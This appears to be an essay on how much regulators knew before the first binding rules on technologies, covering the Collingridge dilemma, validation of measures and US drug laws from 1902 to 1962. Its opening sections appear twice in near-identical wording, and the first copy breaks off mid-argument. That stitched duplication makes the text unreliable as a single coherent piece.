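# Did regulators understand the science before the first binding rules on new technologies?

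## What it means to understand a technology before regulating it

Governments have repeatedly had to write rules for technologies that scientists were still working out. The first binding rule in a field is the earliest one whose breach could lead to a penalty or the loss of funding or an approval. The people who wrote the first binding rules for drugs, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), aviation software, privacy and cryptography knew very different amounts about what they were regulating. How much they knew, and whether it mattered, bears on an old dispute about when to regulate new technologies, which has lately extended to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

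One side of the dispute expects regulators to get rules wrong when they write them before understanding the science. Easterbrook (1996), a US appeals judge discussing property on the internet, wrote in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* that "Error in legislation is common", above all when technology is "galloping forward". He thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and that whatever he knew would be out of date within five years. The law had not even settled who could copy what on a photocopier, a machine everybody understood. So he wanted legislators to make rules clear, create property rights where none existed, and leave people to bargain.

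Critics of waiting argue that it is also a decision, and that it leaves others to set the rules. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and machine learning*, give the internet as an example. No Western government wanted to be the first to regulate it, so legislators passed scattered laws on copyright and hate speech, and by about 2010 a few large platforms effectively set the rules online. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that legislators who demand too much evidence will systematically neglect certain risks. They also point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" have been used as a delaying tactic, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

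In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between acting too early and acting too late a fallacy, because legislators can amend a rule once they know more. They admit, though, that agreement on a rule is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them. Easterbrook had a similar worry and wanted the first allocation of rights to be "easy to reverse" because the people making it would probably get it wrong. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on a factual question, how hard it is to correct a mistake later.

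### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it, but once the harm is obvious, bringing the technology under control takes a lot of time and money. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 changing the car's design or use would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage decades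 later, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument. The rest is more hopeful. Collingridge thought prediction would not work, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable, such as building several small units instead of one huge one, keeping fixed costs low, and keeping more than one option available. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and then undo the damage at little expense.

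Croy found a flaw in this argument. Corrigibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it, and that takes some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, because they had neither the foresight nor the instruments. If prediction is impossible, the advice to stay flexible doesn't help in any particular case. Croy denied that total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late are the only two possibilities. For most technologies, people can predict some of the effects to some degree.

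In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson makes a related point that seems to me more damaging to the strict version of the dilemma.

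## What it means to understand a technology before regulating it

Governments have repeatedly had to write rules for technologies that scientists were still working out. The first binding rule in a field is the earliest one whose breach could lead to a penalty or the loss of funding or an approval. Drugs, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), aviation software, privacy and cryptography each have such a rule, and the people who wrote them knew very different amounts about what they were regulating. How much they knew, and whether it mattered, is relevant to an old dispute about when to regulate, which has recently turned to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

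One side of the dispute expects rules made before the science is understood to be wrong. Easterbrook (1996), a US appeals judge, wrote in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a paper about property on the internet, that "Error in legislation is common", above all when technology is "galloping forward". He thought lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false, and that whatever he knew would be out of date within five years. The law had not even settled who could copy what on a photocopier, which everybody understood. So he wanted legislators to make rules clear, create property rights where none existed, and let people bargain.

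Others respond that waiting is also a decision, and that it lets someone else set the rules. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and machine learning*, give the example of the internet. No Western government wanted to be the first to regulate it, so legislators passed scattered laws on copyright and hate speech, and by about 2010 a few large platforms effectively set the rules online. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that legislators who demand too much evidence can systematically neglect certain risks. They also note that calls for "evidence-based policy" have been used as a delaying tactic before, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

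In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between acting too early and acting too late a fallacy, because legislators can amend a rule once they know more. They admit, though, that agreement on a rule is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to stay in place even when new evidence supports changing them. Easterbrook had a similar worry and wanted the first allocation of rights to be "easy to reverse" because the people making it might well get it wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to correct a mistake later, which is a factual question.

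### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of the timing problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it, but once the harm is obvious, bringing the technology under control takes a lot of time and money. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 changing the car's design or use would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later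 everyone could see the damage, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing other technologies as well.

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which is more hopeful. Collingridge thought early prediction was futile, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable, such as building many small units instead of a few huge ones, or holding fixed costs down. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply and undo the damage at little expense.

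Croy found a flaw in this advice. Keeping a technology corrigible costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, because they had neither the foresight nor the instruments. If prediction really is impossible, the advice to stay flexible doesn't help in any particular case. Croy's answer was that people can predict some of the effects of most technologies, to some degree, so they aren't limited to total ignorance or knowledge that comes too late.

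The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, raises a stronger objection to the strict version of the dilemma. When a new factory process burns a familiar fuel or leaks a familiar chemical, regulators can work out much of the danger from what they already know, whereas Collingridge assumed that a new technology's risks must be obscure. Parson thinks most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years were of this kind, though control usually lagged well behind the technology and advocates of control often lost the first political fights. So the novelty of a technology is a poor guide to how much a regulator can know about it.

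### Mechanism and measurement

Understanding a technology can mean two things. One is mechanistic knowledge, which is knowing how the technology produces its effects well enough to predict them in new conditions. The other is having a measure, which is a repeatable procedure that gives a number or a verdict for the property a rule regulates. People can have either without the other.

Researchers know a good deal about how sleepiness causes crashes. In 1998 the NCSDR/NHTSA Expert Panel, a US group on driver fatigue, explained that it slows reactions and weakens vigilance, attention and information processing. One experiment found that 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired people at least as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05. But the panel knew of no blood or breath test that could show how sleepy a driver had been, and police still have none for use after a crash. Macek (2026)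 notes in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* that the crash itself tends to wake the driver.

The lack of a test for drowsiness greatly affects the statistics. US police reports attributed 633 road deaths in 2023 to drowsy driving, while a statistical model based on closer crash investigations implies about 6,300. Only two states, Arkansas and New Jersey, have traffic laws that mention drowsy driving specifically. The lack of a test is probably not the only reason so few do, but it is hard to set a legal limit on something officers cannot measure.

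The thermometer is the opposite case. A parent can measure a child's fever to a tenth of a degree, and another parent with another thermometer will get much the same number. They can do this without knowing what is causing the fever, but they can't tell from the reading alone whether the fever will rise overnight or which medicine will help.

### What validation adds

A validated measure agrees across laboratories and tracks the harm or benefit it stands for, since a repeatable result can still measure the wrong thing. This definition is close to the one adopted for toxicity tests by the OECD (2005), the intergovernmental body whose test guidelines many chemical regulators use. In the OECD's definition, "reliability" means that laboratories following the same protocol get the same results, within one laboratory, between laboratories and over time. "Relevance" means that the result correctly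 measures or predicts the effect of concern.

The people validating a toxicity test publish a detailed protocol and have laboratories run it on a set of reference chemicals, preferably coded so that the laboratories don't know which is which. They report how far the results vary within and between laboratories. Then they compare the results with what toxicologists already know about those chemicals, including their effects on the species the test is meant to protect.

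Cannabis and alcohol show why a reliable measurement is not enough. Laboratories can detect THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, in a driver's blood. But THC dissolves in fat and the body releases it slowly, so some studies have found it in blood 30 days after use, though the acute effects last only hours. Compton (2017) concluded in *Marijuana-Impaired Driving*, a report to the US Congress, that THC concentration correlates so poorly with impairment that a fixed legal limit would not be meaningful. Impairment from alcohol follows its concentration in the blood fairly closely, and by the 1960s researchers could estimate a driver's crash risk at different concentrations.

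Many rules rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the property the rule is meant to address. Examples include the length of a cryptographic key and the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Medicine has a strict standard for validating proxies. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint (a stand-in for benefit to the patient) as validated only when it has a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data showing that a change in the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. This is stricter than requiring a correlation, which can break down under untested conditions.

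Formal validation is also fairly recent. Toxicologists agreed the principles behind OECD Guidance Document 34 at a workshop in Solna, Sweden, in 1996. The OECD acknowledged that regulators accept many older tests that never went through the procedure, and its own guidelines largely rest on such tests. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* reports that the document is being revised, with completion expected in 2027. An early rule is therefore better judged by whether laboratories agreed in practice and whether anyone had shown the link to harm than by whether its test was formally validated.

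### What a rule can require, and how hard it binds

What regulators can measure limits the kind of rule they can sensibly write. A performance rule sets a result that firms must achieve in a test, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical. A process rule governs how people make, document or check a thing. It might prescribe a type of ventilation, or require each factory to analyse its own hazards and write a plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that performance rules suit cases where the government can cheaply measure the outcome, or a proxy that correlates well with it. They see the strongest case for compulsory planning where the government cannot do this and firms differ too much for one prescribed technology to suit them all. But a firm may write a plan that does little for the public, and a regulator who cannot measure the outcome will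 struggle to notice.

Rules also bind in different ways. The plainest kinds are laws backed by fines or prison sentences, and licensing systems that ban sales of a product until an authority approves it. Licensing shifts the burden of evidence to the developer, who has to produce data before there is any experience of the product in use. Black and Murray observe that governments now tend to require prior approval mainly where safety or security is at stake.

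Funding conditions apply only to those who accept the money. A university that breaks one may lose its grants, but a company paying for its own research can lawfully ignore it. Procurement standards limit which products a government agency will buy. A firm that never sells to the government does not have to meet them, although it may find it cheaper to build one version for everybody.

An "acceptable means of compliance" looks even less strict. The regulator sets a broad requirement and publishes one method it will accept as meeting it. An applicant may propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is as good, which can be so expensive that the official method is compulsory in practice. All of these count as binding because anyone who ignores them can lose money, a contract or an approval, but a voluntary code with no such consequence does not.

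Laws can also give the same measure more force over time. US laws first treated certain blood alcohol levels as presumptive evidence of impairment, so a driver could still argue that he or she was not impaired. Later laws made it a crime to drive at or above a set level, as Compton recounts. Drivers could still dispute the reading, but it no longer helped to show that they were driving well. The link between the measure and the harm therefore matters more when a rule is stricter.

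### Three ways for a rule to last

People who say a rule "stood the test of time" may mean any of three things. Legal survival means that the statute, guideline or standard is still in force. Survival of content means that it still requires substantially the same things in practice. Success means that it reduced the harm it was meant to prevent.

Suppose that in 1990 a country passes a law to protect gardeners' hearing that bans shops from selling lawnmowers louder than 90 decibels at ten metres. Thirty years later the law is still in force, but officials now measure the noise at the operator's ear, have lowered the limit twice and have exempted battery mowers, so little of the original content remains. Gardeners' hearing has not improved, because they have all bought leaf blowers, which the law does not cover.

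Parliament might instead have repealed the law in 2005 because every manufacturer had switched to quiet electric motors and hearing loss had fallen. The repealed law might still have been a success, though the quiet motors might have arrived without it. Or the 90-decibel limit might have stood for thirty years because nobody made the effort to reopen it. If rules persist by default, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser suggest, a rule's long life is weak evidence that it was good.

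Success is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires measuring the harm itself. If a country banned drowsy driving, police reports and the statistical model would give baseline estimates of deaths that differ by a factor of ten, and a change in how officers fill in forms could look like a fall in deaths.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a drug law and to a cryptographic standard:

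- What did the rule's authors know of the mechanism? The relevant knowledge is what was available when they wrote the rule, including knowledge of older technologies that cause harm in the same way.
- What could they measure? It matters whether laboratories agreed on the result, and whether anyone had shown that it tracked the harm.
- What did the rule demand? It may have set a result to reach, a process to follow or a proxy to count, and it may have bound everyone or only those who wanted a grant, a contract or a certificate.
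- What became of it? Legal survival, survival of content and success need separate answers, and for some rules nobody collected the data to answer the last.

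## Drug laws from 1902 to 1962 and their laboratory assays, animal tests and clinical trials

The US Congress passed four important drug laws between 1902 and 1962. They are useful to compare because their general purpose stayed the same while the science changed a great deal. In 1902 scientists could measure the strength of one new medicine quite accurately without knowing its active ingredient. By 1962 they knew how to find out whether almost any drug worked, but few companies had done so.

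### The antitoxin deaths of 1901

Diphtheria is a bacterial infection of the throat that once killed thousands of American children every year. Much of the harm comes from a toxin the bacteria release. In 1890 the German physician Emil von Behring found that an animal injected with small doses of the toxin develops a substance in its blood, called antitoxin, that neutralises the toxin. Within a few years health departments and companies were making antitoxin in bulk. They injected horses with toxin, bled them and bottled the serum, the liquid left once blood has clotted.

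Doctors had good reason to think diphtheria serum worked. Parascandola reports in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics* that the death rate among diphtheria patients in Paris hospitals fell from 52 to 25 percent with the treatment. Such figures can be misleading because diphtheria is more severe in some years than in others. The Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger ran a better test in 1896 and 1897, giving serum only to patients who arrived on alternate days. According to *Diphtheria antitoxin treatment*, a review of the treatment's history, 8 of the 239 patients who received serum died, compared with 30 of the 245 who did not.

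In the autumn of 1901, 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus after receiving antitoxin made by the city's own health department. The serum came from a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim. *Hero Horses in the Fight Against Disease* (Richter and Emrich, 2021) recounts that Jim's handlers bled him on 30 September, noticed signs of tetanus the next day and killed him the day after that. According to the department's records, none of this batch left the laboratory, but the coroner found that some had gone out labelled as a batch from August. An assistant bacteriologist, who had kept quiet out of friendship for his superior, Amand Ravold, eventually testified that Ravold had not tested the serum on guinea pigs before releasing it.

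Bacteriologists already knew that serum could carry tetanus, so the cause was not a gap in the science. Earlier that year, *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* (1901) had reported some twenty deaths in Italy from serum made in Milan. By 1895 the Prussian board of health had decided to have all serum tested for purity and strength before use, according to *The Diphtheria Cure*, an American notice of that year. Joseph Kinyoun, the US official who sent the news home, warned that businesses would soon be selling worthless serum in America. In April 1901 a British writer in *The Antitoxin Treatment of Diphtheria* (1901) asked for a central laboratory to do the same two tests.

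Congress regulated these products only after the deaths in St Louis and the deaths of nine more children in New Jersey from contaminated smallpox vaccine. It passed *An Act To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins* (1902), now usually called the Biologics Control Act. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, notes that President Theodore Roosevelt signed it without publicity. The act required a federal licence for anyone making these products for sale across state lines, required expiry dates on them, and let government officials inspect the premises. Most of these requirements governed process, which suited the St Louis disaster, since bad record-keeping and a skipped test had caused it.

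### How Ehrlich's antitoxin unit worked

Besides the risk of contamination, a child could die because the antitoxin serum was too weak, and nobody could judge its strength by looking at it. Chemists had not isolated the antitoxin, so they could not weigh it and could only measure its effects.

Behring's first method of measuring the strength of antitoxin used guinea pigs. Huddleston's *Therapeutic Use of Antitoxin* explained it to American doctors in 1895. The tester found the smallest amount of toxin that would kill a 250-gram guinea pig and mixed ten times that amount with some of the serum. If a guinea pig given the mixture died, the tester repeated the test with more serum. Behring called a serum "normal" if a tenth of a millilitre saved the animal, and defined one unit as the antitoxin in one millilitre of normal serum. New York's horses were then producing serum with 300 to 2,000 units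 per millilitre.

This method depends on the toxin staying the same, but toxin changes over time. In *On the Estimation of Free Diphtheria Toxin*, Craw and Dean followed one batch at the Lister Institute in London. Between October 1901 and February 1905 the smallest lethal dose rose from 0.002 to 0.004 millilitres, so the toxin had lost half its power to kill. But a given volume still used up as much antitoxin as before. A tester who always started from ten lethal doses would have used 0.02 millilitres of toxin in 1901 and 0.04 in 1905. Neutralising the larger amount takes twice as much serum, so an unchanged serum would have seemed half as strong.

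The German scientist Paul Ehrlich solved this problem by keeping a standard antitoxin instead of a standard toxin. He published the method in 1897 in *Die Wertbestimmung des Diphtherieheilserums* ("determining the value of diphtheria serum"). It has four steps:

1. Take the amount of the standard serum that contains one unit.
2. Mix it with different amounts of a toxin and inject each mixture into a healthy guinea pig of 250 to 280 grams. Find the amount of toxin that leaves just enough unneutralised to kill the animal in four or five days. Ehrlich called this the L+ dose.
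3. Mix the L+ dose of the same toxin with different amounts of the serum to be tested, and inject these mixtures into more guinea pigs.
4. Find the amount of the new serum with which the animals again die on the fourth or fifth day. It has neutralised as much toxin as the standard did, so it contains one unit.

If 1/250 of a millilitre of the new serum has the same effect as one standard unit, the serum contains 250 units per millilitre, and a doctor who wants to give a child 1,000 units injects 4 millilitres. If 1/1,000 of a millilitre is enough, the serum contains 1,000 units per millilitre and the same dose takes 1 millilitre. Changes in the toxin no longer matter, because the tester uses the same toxin on the standard and on the new serum. For example, the L+ dose of Craw and Dean's old batch stayed at about 0.14 millilitres, although that amount held roughly 70 lethal doses when the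 toxin was fresh and 35 when it was old.

Individual guinea pigs still varied a lot. Craw and Dean report 33 animals that received one unit of antitoxin with nearly the same amount of toxin. Ten died on the second day, fifteen on the third and three on the fourth or fifth, and five were still alive after the sixth. A serum therefore could not be judged reliably from a single animal. But the averages over many animals were stable, and they put the error in the mean L+ dose at 2 percent at most.

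Different laboratories could also get the same result. In the 1920s Glenny, Pope and colleagues noted that the Ehrlich unit matched the official standards in Frankfurt and Washington. They were comparing the guinea pig test with a quicker one done in glassware. For twelve samples from one horse, the guinea pig readings were two to three times as high, so a laboratory that switched methods could have reported a different strength for the same serum. When the US government issued a similar unit for tetanus antitoxin, British researchers checked the toxin that came with it. *On the American Method of Standardizing Tetanus Antitoxin* reports that the stated lethal dose killed 14 of 17 guinea pigs within the specified time, over almost two years of testing.

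French researchers at first thought the unit did not track how well a serum treated patients, because they believed that horse serum contained other healing substances and that the volume of serum mattered more than the number of units. In New York, Steinhardt and Banzhaf, in *The relative value of antitoxin and other curative substances in antidiphtheric serum*, infected guinea pigs with three strains of the bacterium and treated them with weak and strong serums. They could detect no protection beyond what the units measured. This was good evidence for guinea pigs, but the evidence in children showed only that serum in general reduced deaths. No comparable trial had tested one number of units against another.

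Scientists had all this without agreeing on how antitoxin worked. A medical writer of the time admitted in *Serum Therapy* that little was certain about how serums acted, and listed several theories. In one, white blood cells were responsible, while in Ehrlich's, "side chains" on cells bound the toxin. Ehrlich also thought that antitoxin neutralised toxin in steps, because toxin was a mixture of several substances, but the chemist Svante Arrhenius and the bacteriologist Thorvald Madsen thought it did so gradually. Antitoxin is an antibody, and chemists did not establish that antibodies are proteins until the 1930s.

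The official American unit for diphtheria antitoxin came after the law, in April 1905, when the government's Hygienic Laboratory published Rosenau's *Immunity unit for standardizing diphtheria antitoxin*. The bulletin set a standard based on Ehrlich's serum. The NIH, which grew out of that laboratory, dates its first standards for vaccines and serums to between 1903 and 1907. Ehrlich's method had been available for five years when Congress passed the act, but the statute did not include it. The serum's strength had not caused the deaths of the St Louis children, but officials used the act's licensing power to introduce a strength standard.

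Licensing also had limits. In 1955 the Public Health Service quickly licensed several companies to make Jonas Salk's new polio vaccine, and some lots from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. Parascandola counts 71 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths. Cutter had tested those lots for live virus and found none because the test was not sensitive enough.

### 1906: a law about what was in the bottle

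The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered drugs in general and banned "adulterated" and "misbranded" products from interstate trade. Congress adopted as its standards the *U.S. Pharmacopeia* and the *National Formulary*, two reference books that gave the composition of common drugs and tests for checking them. A government chemist could buy a bottle of laudanum, measure how much morphine it contained and compare the result with the book. Makers also had to name on the label any of eleven dangerous ingredients in a medicine, including opium and alcohol. Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that this requirement alone led many manufacturers to stop using those ingredients.

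Chemical analysis could show what was in a medicine, but not whether it cured anyone. After failing to get Congress to set up a federal review of new drugs, the American Medical Association created its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. The council analyzed drugs' contents and awarded a seal to acceptable ones. Companies could advertise only drugs with the seal in the association's journal. The council wanted to use clinical studies to judge whether drugs worked, but it had no money for them and no authority to demand them, so it relied on the opinions of respected specialists.

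In *U.S. v. Johnson* (1911), a case about a product sold as a cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 act's ban on false statements covered only what was in the drug, not false claims of a cure. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, thought Congress had meant to police plain matters of fact and not to set standards where medical opinion was widely divided. Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented, arguing that some claims of a cure are simply false. Both had a point, because doctors in 1911 disagreed about many remedies and had no accepted procedure for settling the matter, but they could tell without a controlled trial that the defendant's tablets did not cure cancer.

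Congress responded the next year with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false claims of a cure if the seller *intended* to defraud the buyer, so prosecutors had to prove what the seller believed. This weakness became obvious in the 1930s with Banbar, a diabetes remedy made with milk sugar and an extract of horsetail, a common weed. Insulin had been available for about a decade, and some diabetics were giving it up for Banbar. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by then in charge, seized the product and took its maker to court. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with their writers' death certificates, which showed that they had died of diabetes. The court still let him go on selling Banbar, because the letters meant he might sincerely have believed that it worked.

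The government's evidence in the Banbar case was strong because diabetics who needed insulin were known to die without it, which gave a clear record to compare Banbar's customers with. By then the science could have supported a ban on at least some worthless drugs, but the wording of the law prevented it. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the agency gathered Banbar and other legal products into an exhibition that a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". The exhibition also included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed people slowly. The bill to replace the 1906 act was still stuck in Congress for five years.

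### 1938: adequate tests that nobody named

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, which treat bacterial infections. Patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory before sending out 633 shipments. The solvent destroyed people's kidneys. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) puts the deaths at 105, many of them children with sore throats.

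The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings could have been prevented with existing science. Ballentine points out that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and that medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Massengill, the manufacturer, had broken no safety rule because none existed. FDA inspectors could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", they would have had no legal power to collect it. They recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

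The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not specify the tests. Animal studies were not compulsory, although officials could ask for them. An application took effect automatically after 60 days, or up to 180 if the FDA extended the period, unless the agency objected. The FDA could therefore object to a drug before it caused deaths, but a drug could also go on sale because officials had not had time to review its application.

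Toxicologists did have a standard measure by then. Because of the variation between guinea pigs that had troubled Craw and Dean, there was no dose above which every animal died and below which none did. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed using the dose that kills half of a group, which became known as the LD50. Near this dose, a small change makes the largest difference to the number of deaths, so testers can estimate it more precisely than the smallest dose that ever kills or the smallest that always kills. Suppose that, in groups of 20 rats, 10 milligrams of a substance kills 2 rats, 20 milligrams kills 10, and 40 milligrams kills 18. The LD50 is 20 milligrams, and another laboratory using the same strain of rat should get a similar figure.

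The LD50 measures sudden death after a large dose. It was little help in detecting slow damage to an organ, cancer, or harm to a fetus, and it could not show how closely a rat resembled a person. If Congress had required a high LD50 for approval, meaning that only a large dose could kill, the rule would have been precise but would have missed many important harms. The law's open wording instead let officials ask for better tests as scientists invented them, and Congress kept the phrase word for word when it rewrote the law in 1962.

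Open wording also meant that the standard depended on what the FDA demanded, which for years was not very much. Junod writes that the scientific methods did not advance as fast as the agency's powers. In 1944 FDA scientists published advice on how to run good drug trials, noting that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation". The agency did stretch the word "safe" to refuse some worthless drugs for cancer and diabetes, on the ground that a drug that does nothing is unsafe for a patient who has a fatal disease and could take a better treatment. But a useless remedy for a minor complaint could be sold if it did no harm.

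### Thalidomide and the tests that missed it

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in the 1950s as a sedative that seemed far safer than older ones. It was sold in more than 40 countries, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 foreign health officials linked it to clusters of babies born with hands growing from their shoulders or feet from their hips. There were eventually thousands of such cases.

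Thalidomide appeared very safe by the standard measure of acute toxicity, the LD50, which is the dose that kills half the animals tested. Grünenthal's researchers could not find a dose large enough to kill their laboratory rodents, so they had no LD50 to report. The result was accurate and repeatable, but the test did not measure harm during pregnancy. Few companies then routinely tested drugs on pregnant animals, and rats and mice turned out to be fairly resistant to the birth defects thalidomide caused in humans. In 1962 G. F. Somers, a pharmacologist at the British company that had sold the drug, produced similar deformities in rabbits. Tests on pregnant animals could therefore have revealed the harm if researchers had chosen a suitable species.

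The United States mostly escaped the thalidomide disaster because of one reviewer. When an American company applied for approval in September 1960, the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician it had just hired. According to the FDA's *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking a Mandate for Drug Efficacy*, she refused to approve the drug because there was little clinical evidence and, in particular, no adequate data on long-term toxicity. The company pressured her and her superiors. It had also given the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients as an experiment, often without anyone telling them it was one, and the FDA later found 17 babies with birth defects linked to it.

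When Kelsey first turned down the thalidomide application, she was worried about a different harm and did not know about the birth defects, but her reasons were still good. The 1938 law put the burden of proof on the company, so she could block a drug for insufficient evidence without having to show what was wrong with it. This is probably the strongest case in this history for requiring approval before sale, because a rule that banned only known dangers would have let thalidomide through.

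The 1938 law was already keeping thalidomide off the American market when Congress passed the 1962 law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since the late 1950s, chiefly about prices. When companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, his staff examined the research. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled applications in which a doctor who had been given samples by the company wrote back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine. Kefauver's bill was in trouble until thalidomide made the news, and then Congress passed it almost unanimously.

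The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made companies prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this requirement would not have stopped it. Other provisions addressed the thalidomide disaster more directly. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, with some exceptions, and the FDA could require animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. The agency also had to explicitly approve each new drug, whereas previously a drug could be sold if the agency did not object in time.

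### How the controlled trial became a legal standard

Proving that a drug works requires knowing what would have happened to similar patients without it. Eight people with colds will recover whether or not a doctor gives them a new drug. Comparing treated with untreated patients solves only part of this problem, because doctors tend to give a promising treatment to the patients they think can tolerate it, so the treated group may have been healthier from the start.

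In Britain after the war there was too little streptomycin, a new antibiotic, to treat everyone with tuberculosis, and the government could not afford to buy more. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used the shortage to justify a trial in which he and his colleagues at the Medical Research Council randomly assigned patients to streptomycin and bed rest, or to bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The trial was not "double-blind", meaning that neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug, because patients knew whether they were having injections. However, the specialists who read the X-rays did not know which group each patient was in. In many patients the bacteria became resistant to streptomycin, and the difference in deaths shrank over the following years, so the six-month result, though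 correct, overstated the lasting benefit.

The method spread slowly. Three years after Hill's results, one expert estimated that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group. But by 1962 researchers in universities, the Veterans Administration and the National Institutes of Health knew how to run a good trial, and Junod writes that they knew more about it than the FDA did.

Congress used this knowledge without spelling it out. A company had to show "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which lawyers regard as a fairly low standard of proof, below the "preponderance" that decides an ordinary civil case. But the law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The industry agreed to this phrase in a last-minute compromise, apparently without seeing its significance, while a government lawyer remarked that it "gives us all kinds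 of power". The law did not specify what made a study well controlled.

The FDA defined "adequate and well-controlled" studies in 1970 because it needed to win in court. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and companies fought to keep theirs on sale. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to withdraw some of them, and a formal hearing for every drug would have taken too long. Under the definition, a company could compare its drug with a placebo, no treatment, another drug, or historical records of similar patients, the kind of evidence that officials had used against Banbar. Studies with no comparison did not count. A company that wanted a hearing needed positive results from at least two clinical studies.

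The courts accepted this. By the end of 1971 the FDA had granted none of the dozens of hearing requests it had dealt with, because hardly any study from before 1962 met the new definition. Requiring two studies was also a crude check on whether a result would repeat. Toxicologists check this by sending the same chemicals to several laboratories.

Unlike an LD50 or an antitoxin unit, a controlled trial can measure a drug's benefit directly if researchers count outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks in patients. If they count something else, they still have to prove that it is linked to the benefit. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, and in 1992 it adopted rules that let it approve some drugs based on a proxy while the company gathers more evidence.

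### The review of the older drugs

The 1962 law led the FDA to check drugs approved under an earlier rule, which regulators have rarely done. About 4,000 drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were still on sale, and in 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels, each with six experts, reviewed about 3,400 formulations in all, which together were approved for some 16,000 uses.

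The panels found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, so a drug that worked well for four of its five listed uses fell into the other 88 percent. By 1984 the FDA had nearly finished acting on the results, in some cases after new trials and court cases. It finally judged about a third of the drugs ineffective, and it took more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations off the market.

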